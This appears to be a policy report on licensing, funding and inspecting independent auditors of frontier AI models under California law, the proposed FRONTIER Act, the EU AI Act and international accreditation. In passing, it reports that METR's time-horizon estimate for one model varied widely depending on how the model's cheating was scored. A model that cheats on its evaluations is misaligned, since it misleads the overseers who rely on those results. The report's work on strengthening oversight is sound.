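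The sentence also applies to any audit done to an identified standard and does not require an IVO to do it. Designation therefore gives the auditor no clear advantage in court. Auditors may still apply for designation because it attracts clients, or because they expect it to become compulsory. For an evaluator with 30 staff, whether to apply will depend on how much paperwork the criteria require.

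### The governor's faster timetable

SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, and AB 1405 gives it until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Newsom shortened both periods on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. The criteria and application requirements for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than under SB 813.

The new date for the register is probably 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must complete key work on the register by then. Mondaq also gives 1 December in its list of deadlines, but gives 1 May elsewhere in the same article. It may have confused the date with the deadline for the IVO criteria, which is 1 May.

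An executive order can speed up an agency's work but can't amend a statute, so the ban on unregistered audits should still begin in January 2029. If the register opens in December 2027, auditors will have 13 months to join before registration becomes mandatory. The order also doesn't guarantee that any IVOs will be designated by May 2027, because applicants can't start preparing in earnest until they have seen the criteria.

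### What California's experts want next

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, and Newsom published the advice on 18 November. The four advisers were Hadfield, the political philosopher Rob Reich, and two former White House officials, Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

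CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the advisers also want the state to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. Together, these recommendations would replace California's voluntary designation with compulsory licensing and audits, close to what Hadfield and Clark proposed.

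The advisers depart from that model by suggesting that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Assignment would remove much of that pressure, but it would also end the competition for clients that is supposed to keep private regulators efficient. The state would also need to know what each auditor is competent to evaluate and when each is available, information that neither California law currently requires auditors to report.

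The advisers would also add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to a $1 million audit. If audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would discourage developers from getting them, even though the state wants more audits. The added cost matters less if every large developer must be audited.

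None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down, but he did not mention licences for auditors in the statement it quotes.

### The FRONTIER Act's federal licence

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, which would create a federal licence. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers that pass the computing threshold by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

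| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit by a competent third party; no licence needed |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, and ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The annual audit is much like the one in Illinois, but it would also cover well-funded start-ups with modest sales, which Illinois exempts. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The IVO also has to judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough, which is much harder.

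The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. On a simple reading, the model passes if the chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, and fails if the chance is 0.3%, an expected loss of $30 billion. No current evaluation can distinguish those two probabilities. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, and the regulations would need rules for handling this uncertainty.

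King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This makes sense when a single model release can make a verification method obsolete. But it leaves whoever grants the licences to decide which methods are adequate, with little guidance from Congress.

That person would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft from June that gave the task to the director of CAISI, which already tests models. The new office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, alongside two other sets of regulations.

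An applicant for a licence submits a plan that describes its methods, how it will keep them up to date, its procedure for correcting faults, any subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the developer it will assess. A firm that tried to reduce its dependence on one client by working for other AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, might therefore become less eligible. A consultancy that resells a developer's models might too.

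### How a verifier would lose its federal licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan was materially misleading, if the verifier seriously departs from the plan or breaches its other duties, or if it loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete, or if the models it verified do not meet the public standard. In the last case, the verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but also to list every conceivable weakness so that they can point to the list later.

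Judging verifiers by results is difficult when the result that matters is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a careless verifier lets each of its four clients run a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, while a careful one keeps the chance at 0.1%. After five years, the careless verifier has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of having had no catastrophe among its clients, compared with 98% for the careful one. The Under Secretary would learn more from near misses and repeated assessments. The bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding.

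It also requires a verifier to report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the report before officials see it. If the verifier decides that new information has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

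A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from its wilful misconduct. This largely solves a small evaluator's problem of insuring itself against a disaster at a client worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It also removes a reason to be careful, so the law has to rely more on the threat of losing the licence to keep verifiers careful.

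Under the bill, every very large developer must hire a licensed verifier starting one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with the capacity to take on an engagement, even if that verifier has room for only one client. If the bill became law in March 2027, the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence took another six months, the duty would start around the end of February 2029. If there were five such developers and still only that one licensed verifier, four of them could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier when none was available. It would be safer to start the one-year period when the licensed verifiers could together serve all the developers. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand.

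ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to weigh costs and benefits when they decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is largely right, because a developer would not need its verifier's approval before a launch, although the government could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI also criticises the clause that overrides state laws for having no end date. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

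According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the override applies to new obligations on AI developers. California's register might survive it, because AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 imposes no duty on developers. The compulsory testing that Newsom's advisers recommend probably would not survive.

The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Jefferson Public Radio reported that Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

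### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU has long used private organisations to check products such as medical devices before they go on sale, and its AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI. Member states designate these organisations, which are called "notified bodies". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an applicant must show a national authority that it is independent and insured, can keep secrets, and has enough qualified staff for the types of system it wants to assess. Applicants usually submit an accreditation certificate as evidence, but those without one can submit other documents.

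The national authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the organisation is accredited and two months if it is not. The shorter period favours accredited applicants, but a specialist whose field has no accreditation scheme yet can still apply. The national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence.

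Few AI systems need to be assessed by a notified body. Systems used in hiring or credit scoring count as high-risk, but their providers generally assess them internally. A biometric system needs an outside check if its provider has not fully applied recognised European standards, or if no such standards exist. AI that forms part of a medical device or a similar product goes through the existing checks for that product.

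General-purpose models are outside this system because it defines risk by intended purpose. A notified body checks whether an AI system is accurate, well documented and open to human oversight for its intended purpose, but a model that can write poetry, code and laboratory instructions has no single purpose to test it against. Lawmakers therefore put these models in a separate chapter of the Act and gave the Commission, through its AI Office, the power to supervise them. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a company builds a high-risk biometric product on a general-purpose model, a notified body may examine the product, but that examination does not assess the model's catastrophic risks.

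A face-recognition company may need an assessor that a government has examined, while a frontier developer that follows the Code of Practice decides for itself, at least initially, whether its outside evaluators are qualified. The EU could also designate bodies to assess general-purpose models, but it would first need criteria for those bodies to apply, and few exist in either the EU or California.

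### From a register to a licence

A new regime could introduce these instruments in stages. A register can open immediately because it excludes almost nobody, and it could give planners the official count of evaluators they lack. California's register will not provide that count as the law is written, because auditors don't have to report how many staff they have or what those staff can do. The agency could probably require this information by regulation.

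It makes sense for the regulator to designate auditors as soon as practical tests exist for the core roles in an audit team. If only a few firms pass, the regulator learns this without having stopped anyone from working. It should not require a licence until the designated firms can handle every compulsory audit and each developer has at least two of them available, so that it can change auditors.

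Delaying licensing is also risky, because developers that dislike strict auditors could give the designated firms too little work for auditing capacity ever to develop. A legislature can reduce that risk by setting the start date for licensing in advance and allowing provisional licences for narrow fields. An evaluator could then qualify to test models' hacking ability in the first year and add loss of control once someone has worked out how to assess it competently.

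| Scheme | Who decides | What competence is tested | Is an audit compulsory? | How status is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California register (AB 1405) | Government Operations Agency | None at entry; the audit team must have the necessary skills | No | Removal for a violation, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |
| California IVO (SB 813) | Government Operations Agency | Risk assessment, methods and technical staff; criteria due by May 2027 | No | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come |
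| California licence (recommended in November 2026) | The state | Technical expertise, with details undecided | Yes | Revocation for lost independence or expertise |
| FRONTIER Act licence (pending bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Every element of the applicant's plan, including methods and staff | Yes, for very large developers | Compulsory revocation on listed grounds, including obsolete methods |
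| EU notified body (AI Act) | National authority; other states and the Commission can object | Staff and procedures for particular types of system, usually shown by accreditation | Only for some high-risk systems; not for general-purpose models | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |

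## Keeping accredited auditors independent and competent

An accreditor's tests show what a firm can do while assessors are watching, but they are weak evidence of how it will act two years later if its largest client objects to a draft finding. A regulator can revoke the firm's licence only after someone discovers that it did bad work.

### Pressures on a competent auditor

A developer usually chooses its own auditor and, unless the auditor refuses payment, pays for the audit. Many schemes forbid pay that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring it more work.

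An auditor that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but according to NPR, it discloses that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say if they want companies to invite them back.

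Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These ties don't show that METR softened a finding, but a reviewer may hesitate to call a safety case careless if a friend wrote it or if she might later want a job at the company.

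Large firms have fewer personal ties to the laboratories but do more business with them. In September, Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company. Another part of Accenture was already helping to sell Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company mentioned the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

The consequences of a lenient audit may also take years to appear. A model with an ability the auditor missed might do no harm until someone misuses it, and by then the lead auditor may have changed jobs.

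### What happened in credit ratings and accounting

The policy analyst Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that these pressures will make a market of private verifiers fail. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an employee of one agency thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, as licensed AI verifiers would, but a strict agency lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only about a decade later, and these were never large enough to threaten its survival.

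Accounting firms face a similar imbalance. The accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000, according to Scholl. That is less than the likely price of one AAL-2 audit. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

The fine needed to deter an auditor from being lenient can be large. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from one developer and would lose the contract if it wrote a harsh report. Over ten years, leniency is worth $2 million. If there is a 20% chance that someone eventually traces a failure to the auditor, the fine must exceed $10 million to make leniency unprofitable. A nonprofit with 30 staff might be unable to pay that much, in which case a larger fine would not deter it any further.

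Scholl thinks customers will not correct the problem either. Building buyers want strict fire codes because they would suffer in a fire. But some AI buyers may prefer a lenient verifier, because it lets the developer focus on new features and much of the potential harm would fall on others.

Supporters of licensing, such as Fathom, Hadfield and Clark, reply that a verifier would be accountable for outcomes, because it could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the public standard. A lenient verifier therefore risks all its business to keep one client. If the auditor in the example had ten such clients, losing its licence would cost it $20 million in profit over the following decade. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $4 million, twice what it gains from leniency. With a 5% chance, the expected loss is $1 million, half the gain, so leniency is still profitable.

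The reply is convincing for failures that happen often enough to be counted, such as users regularly getting around filters. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because even a careless verifier will probably go years without one. The threat of losing a licence also has to be believable. If two firms do all the audits, revoking one firm's licence removes half the available auditing capacity, and both firms know that.

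### Paying auditors from a common fund

Under pooled funding, developers no longer pay their auditors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together its founding members to provide the first money. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should both contribute. Anthropic has also endorsed the idea of pooled funding.

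A fund could make audits cheaper for small developers. Eight Illinois audits at $2 million each would cost $16 million a year. If the eight companies had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.016% of revenue would pay for all the audits. A company with revenue of $500 million would then contribute $80,000 instead of $2 million. The largest developers would pay more than under direct contracts, so they might refuse to join a voluntary fund.

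Who administers the fund matters as much as the money. If the Frontier Model Forum also selected the auditors, no single developer would control its own audit, but the developers together could still favour auditors they found agreeable. A public body or a board with a majority from outside the industry would be safer. The best evidence for pooled funding comes from bank and nuclear regulators, which are funded by industry fees, but those regulators also have a legal right of entry. An AI auditor paid by a fund would still depend on the developer for access unless the law guaranteed it.

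### Letting someone else choose the auditor

Under assignment, a regulator or the fund chooses the auditor, perhaps by lottery, so a developer cannot reject a strict firm in favour of a lenient one. Newsom's advisers suggested that California consider assigning evaluations, and reformers discussed compulsory random assignment for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that under assignment a firm with better methods would win no more work than its rivals, which would remove the incentive to innovate that is supposed to justify a market of verifiers.

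A weighted lottery would preserve some of that incentive. Suppose an oversight body scores three firms at 90, 60 and 30 for the accuracy of their past audits and assigns work in proportion to the scores. Their chances of getting each audit would be 50%, 33% and 17%. Each firm could win more work by improving its methods but not by pleasing a developer. This works only if the body can measure accuracy, which takes regular inspections and tests on models with known flaws.

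The larger obstacle to choosing auditors by lottery is the shortage of firms. According to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, cited by NPR, only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, and most of them could not lead a frontier audit. If six could, but two were busy, one advised the developer and another had just audited it, only two would remain for the lottery. An assigned auditor may also need weeks to learn how the company works. A regulator could make this happen less often by assigning each auditor for two or three years, with the end date fixed in advance so that a harsh first report could not shorten the contract.

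### Cooling-off periods in both directions

A cooling-off period temporarily bars people who leave a developer from auditing it, and auditors from joining a company they have just audited. Brundage and colleagues note that such periods are standard in finance and information security, and say they help reduce bias from familiarity and self-interest. California's new law sets a 12-month cooling-off period for people who come from the developer but hardly restricts auditors who later join the developer.

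The rule for new arrivals is less restrictive than it seems, because it only bars them from auditing their former employer. A former OpenAI engineer, for example, can audit Anthropic on her first day. The rule becomes hard to work around when most of a firm's engineers come from one laboratory, but such a firm probably should not be auditing that laboratory.

The rule for departures hurts recruitment more. An evaluator who audits three of eight frontier developers in a year could not take a job at any of the three the year after. This would deter some good candidates, especially since audit organisations cannot match the shares that developers offer. One compromise is a six-month ban with pay, which would cost $300,000 per person at the staff cost of $600,000 a year used earlier. A regime could limit the expense by applying the ban only to those who make the main judgements.

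Waiting periods do not remove conflicts of interest that arise from friendship. NPR reports that METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project requires against possible bias. This is reasonable in a small field, but an accreditor should see how METR applies the policy, because a firm that badly needs a particular expert has a reason to judge her conflict acceptable.

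### The AEF-1 standard and the evaluators' letter

Disclosure is the cheapest of the remedies, and evaluators have already begun to use it. Several have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. From their account and NPR's, its provisions include:

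- disclosure of who the evaluator is, what the evaluation covers, and any limits on access or publication;
- disclosure of possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence;
- payment that does not depend on the results;
- the evaluator's freedom to choose its own methods, measures and criteria for success;
- enough time, which often means at least 20 business days.

SecureBio, which follows principles that expand on the AEF-1 standard, disclosed that it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra. AEF-1 can let readers see how rushed an evaluation was, but it did not get SecureBio more time. It also provides no inspector to check that an evaluator has disclosed everything. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent watchdogs check evaluations against the standard and that public registers list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They cite evidence that disclosing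 the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays for it.

According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging advanced AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who meaningfully disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. The signatories, who included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, also suggested that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees.

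A developer would have less power over each evaluator if several groups had access. If it shut one out after a harsh report, the others would still have access and could report the exclusion. Using several groups would also put more strain on the supply of evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the access the letter demands, but not to the number of groups. OpenAI works with several groups but gives them narrower access.

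Siegel-Singh thinks evaluators should share their results so that others in the field can judge their quality. Publishing results would help with tests of ordinary behaviour, but much of the evidence about biological weapons or the security of model weights has to stay confidential, so someone authorised to read the full file has to judge that work.

### Legal protection without a gap

Fear of a lawsuit can also sway an honest auditor. A developer might sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, and accident victims might sue the auditor for missing the danger. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have far less money than developers and may sensibly decline to examine the riskiest systems, which need it most.

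When researchers test a model without a contract, the developer can suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of service. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop at which many speakers called for legal and technical "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, like the protections security researchers have.

A safe harbour for auditors could leave victims with nobody to sue. Suppose a model causes $500 million of damage. If the law makes the auditor immune and lets the developer escape liability by showing its audit certificate, the victims recover nothing. The safe harbour must therefore leave the developer's liability intact. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they followed established best practices, disclosed problems responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. An auditor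 who skipped a standard test would lose the protection. The FRONTIER Act's immunity is much broader, because a verifier that was merely careless would keep it.

These laws would not protect the developer's employees, whom auditors need to interview. After OpenAI's dismissals, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes his post and OpenAI's response disputing his account of the firings. A safe harbour for auditors therefore also needs a rule that forbids retaliation against staff who answer an auditor's questions.

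### Why a bounty for bad news can backfire

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to show how paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch can fail. The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the auditors' rewards but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones.

Each auditor first decides whether to be thorough. A thorough audit costs 1 unit more than a cursory one. In the main example, a thorough auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a cursory one has no chance. The companies know whether their auditor is thorough before they decide how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their auditor is thorough. Unsafe companies develop AI faster and may win the market, but they risk a disaster.

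The bounty pays an auditor 1.2 units when it catches an unsafe company. The paper's "vigilant incentives" scheme pays every auditor 1.2 units at the start, and the government takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor let an unsafe company through. The table applies the paper's formulas to these values.

| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: cheap auditor | Vigilant pay: thorough auditor | Vigilant pay: cheap auditor |
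|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row matters most because it shows the case where a thorough auditor changes what companies do. With a bounty, a thorough auditor makes companies act safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. Auditors then learn to do cheap audits, and the companies become unsafe again. With vigilant pay, a thorough auditor keeps its 1.2 units and ends up 0.2 ahead, while a cheap one has to return the money.

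The other rows show why vigilant pay does not work perfectly. When companies are always safe, an auditor that skips the work still keeps the full payment, so auditors can become complacent. When companies are always unsafe, even a thorough auditor will often miss one and lose its payment.

Bova models how behaviour develops by having auditors and companies gradually copy their more successful peers. Bounties have almost no effect on safety in the long run. Vigilant pay makes many auditors thorough when society would benefit from caution but competition pushes companies to take risks. Making bounties 20% of the total reward is enough to destabilise the system, though a 10% share does less damage. In the model, a government regulator that is always thorough reduces risk more than auditors do, but it also slows companies down more often when the danger is low.

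The result supports paying auditors for good work whether or not they find a problem. A fund could hold back a fifth of each fee for three years, then release it unless an inspector had found a serious lapse that the auditor should have caught. An accreditor should also avoid ranking auditors by how many faults they report, since that would reward them for each fault and tempt them to exaggerate.

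But the model only loosely resembles the frontier industry. When Bova reduces the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, vigilant pay becomes less effective, and Illinois will probably cover only five to eight. The model leaves out collusion, and it matches each company with an auditor, so companies cannot shop around for a lenient one as the banks did. It also assumes that the government can discover what the auditors missed, which the government must do to know when to take the money back.

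### A board that audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would find what auditors miss. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. To prevent capture by the AI or audit industry, they recommend varied funding and a board with significant representation from outside both industries.

The PCAOB oversees a mature profession and had roughly 900 staff in 2024. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. In these cases the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, the first inspections under an AI regime are likely to find many faults, because its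 auditors have newer methods and less practice.

An AI board would need far fewer people. The middle staffing case has 20 audit teams, each doing one audit a year. Suppose the board inspects the files of five audits a year, at three person-months each, and repeats a quarter of the work in two of them. Since a full audit takes 24 person-months, each partial repeat takes six. The total of 27 person-months would require about four staff if they spend 60% of their time on inspections. At $600,000 each, they would cost about $2.3 million a year, or about 6% of the $40 million spent on the 20 audits. The board would also need lawyers, investigators and people to write standards, so 15 to 20 staff is a more realistic minimum.

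### One inspection, step by step

Suppose an auditor has signed an AAL-2 opinion that a developer followed its release policy and that its model is poor at hacking. The board picks this audit at random for inspection after the auditor signs, so the auditor could not have prepared this file more carefully than others. Two inspectors collect the complete file, including the unredacted evidence and every draft.

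The inspectors check independence first. They compare the team's past employers, shares and other contracts with its disclosures and find no problem. But the drafts show that the auditor originally wrote that managers had "skipped a required review". After the developer complained, the auditor changed this in the final report to say that the company's reviews were "still evolving". The inspectors ask what new evidence justified the change, and the lead auditor has none.

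The inspectors then check the auditor's conclusion about the release policy. The auditor read 20 of the company's several hundred release decisions and saw no lapses. The inspectors read 60 others and find three (5%) in which nobody carried out a required check. An honest auditor can easily miss lapses that rare in a sample of 20, so this one may have been unlucky, but the sample was too small to support such a confident conclusion.

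Meanwhile, a second team repeats the hacking test on a stored copy of the same model. The auditor reported success in 22 of 100 attempts, and the second team gets 41. Some difference is normal, so the inspectors calculate the standard error, which measures how far two such results would typically differ by chance:

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.064

The gap of 0.19 is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the attempts were independent. The original transcripts show that a broken tool caused it, producing the same error message dozens of times. The second team should not blame the auditor for missing a technique that nobody knew at the time, but a competent evaluator would have noticed the error messages.

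The auditor gets a chance to respond before the board decides. The findings differ in seriousness, and the penalties should too.

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Sample too small | Correct the report and use larger samples in future |
| Broken tool | Suspend accreditation for hacking tests until the firm passes a new practical test |
| Finding softened without new evidence | Fine the firm, investigate its other audits, and suspend the lead auditor's certificate |

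If the investigation shows that the firm softened its findings for several clients, the board should revoke its accreditation. In a market of two or three firms, the board could first bar the firm from taking new clients and move its current audits to other teams over several months. This makes revocation easier to carry out and so a more credible threat. The board should also publish the results of its investigation, since customers may be relying on the firm's faulty opinions.

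This kind of inspection requires access that few developers now allow. The developer has to keep a copy of the tested model and let a second team see its confidential material. The simplest solution is to require both in every audit contract.

Inspections can distort audits too. If the board looks mainly for missing documents, auditors will spend their time producing documents. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Inspectors can guard against this better by repeating the auditors' work than by reading their files, because repeating a test can show that the original result was wrong even when the paperwork is complete.

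Creating a board with legal powers may take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent watchdogs that report at least quarterly on the number and quality of audits. The watchdogs could measure, for example, how often two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. But without legal powers, a watchdog would need the developer's permission to read a confidential audit file, so it would depend on the developer's goodwill, as the auditors do.

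## Having an audit accepted in other jurisdictions

An oversight board has authority only in its own country, but a frontier developer may sell the same model in dozens of countries. Each country may want an audit by someone it trusts, and most would have to ask the same few evaluators. Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts audits, certificates or accreditations issued in another. This saves the evaluators' time, but an error in one audit then affects every jurisdiction that relied on it.

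### Four things a jurisdiction can recognise

Suppose a British laboratory finds that a model completes 41 of 100 hacking tasks, and a UKAS-accredited auditor uses that score in a signed opinion that the developer's safeguards are adequate. A Canadian regulator that receives the file could accept any of four things.

| What Canada accepts | In the example | What Canada has to trust |
|---|---|---|
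| Test data | The score of 41 out of 100 | The laboratory used a sound method on the right model |
| Audit conclusion | The opinion that the safeguards are adequate | The auditor's criteria and judgement are close to Canada's own |
| The auditor's accreditation | The auditor may do audits for Canada too | The auditor is competent and independent |
| The accreditor | Any auditor that UKAS approves for this work may do so | UKAS will keep choosing and supervising auditors well |

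If Canada accepts only the score, it can still decide that 41 is too many. If it accepts the opinion, it gives up that decision, so the two countries first need to agree on what "adequate" means. If it accepts the auditor's accreditation, it can still tell the auditor what to examine. Accepting the accreditor is the most open-ended commitment because it covers firms that don't exist yet.

Test data are the easiest of the four to recognise in frontier AI, but a foreign regulator needs the transcripts and the scoring rule as well as the number. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

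### How accreditors recognise one another

A worldwide system for recognising accreditors already exists. Until the end of 2025 two organisations ran it: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), mainly for certifiers. Global ACI, a nonprofit registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026 (*Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). Its single Multilateral Recognition Arrangement continues the two earlier ones. The earlier laboratory arrangement alone had 121 signatories from 122 economies, according to ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat*.

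According to IAF's *Evaluation Process*, each accreditor in the forum's arrangement promised to keep meeting ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, and to recognise the competence and impartiality of accreditations granted by all the others. UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026).

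The promise depends on peer evaluation, in which a team from other accreditors examines an applicant's work against ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups organise most of these visits. In the European group, 44 of the 47 members have signed the recognition agreement, and 21 evaluations were scheduled for 2026, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026).

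Accreditors are recognised separately for each activity. Global ACI's *Signature Sheet, Global-ACI Mutual Recognition Arrangement* shows that Lithuania's accreditor gained recognition for testing in January 2018 but for certifying management systems only in July 2019. An activity can be very broad, though. Testing under ISO/IEC 17025 includes soil chemistry, and it can include tests of a model's hacking ability if an accreditor agrees to assess them. Other countries could therefore end up recognising an accredited hacking test even though no peer evaluator had watched that accreditor assess an AI laboratory.

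A separate category for frontier AI would solve this but take time. European accreditors have had trained evaluators and a working system for biobanks, which store biological samples, since 2023. The biobank agreement takes effect once two accreditors have passed an examination. At least nine were willing to be examined, but the agreement had still not taken effect by June 2026. At that pace, if accreditors began preparing a category for AI evaluation in early 2027, it would not be ready until after mid-2030.

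A specialist body could write the technical criteria and leave general accreditors to apply them. OIML's *Global ACI* explains that the certification system for measuring instruments already works with the worldwide arrangement in this way. Accreditors assess participating laboratories using guidance that measurement specialists helped to write. An organisation such as the AI Evaluator Forum could be the specialist body for model tests.

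Membership alone does not oblige any government to accept anything. DAkkS (2026), Germany's accreditation body, points out that recognition follows only when a law or contract refers to the arrangement. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) includes a model clause for legislators that accepts results from any body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement for the relevant standard and scope. Neither SB 813 nor the audit provision in the Illinois Act contains such a clause.

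The transition was still incomplete in April 2026, when Germany's DAkkS was attending the new organisation's meetings as an observer. DAkkS had said it intended to join, but European accreditors wanted changes to the statutes first, and the German economics ministry would make the final decision.

### The EU's rule for foreign assessors

Under *Article 39* of the EU's AI Act, the authorities may let an assessment firm from outside the Union do a notified body's work only if the EU has concluded an agreement with the firm's home country. The firm must also meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

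An explanatory recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* supports recognising the results of competent assessors wherever they are based, in line with the EU's World Trade Organization commitments. The rule is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so it could one day let an American firm assess a face-recognition product for the European market, but it does not cover general-purpose models.

For those models, a developer that follows the Code of Practice can hire a qualified American evaluator without any agreement between governments. The EU's AI Office does not have to accept the evaluator's conclusions. European officials can therefore easily get foreign test data, but they have not recognised any foreign auditor or accreditor in this field.

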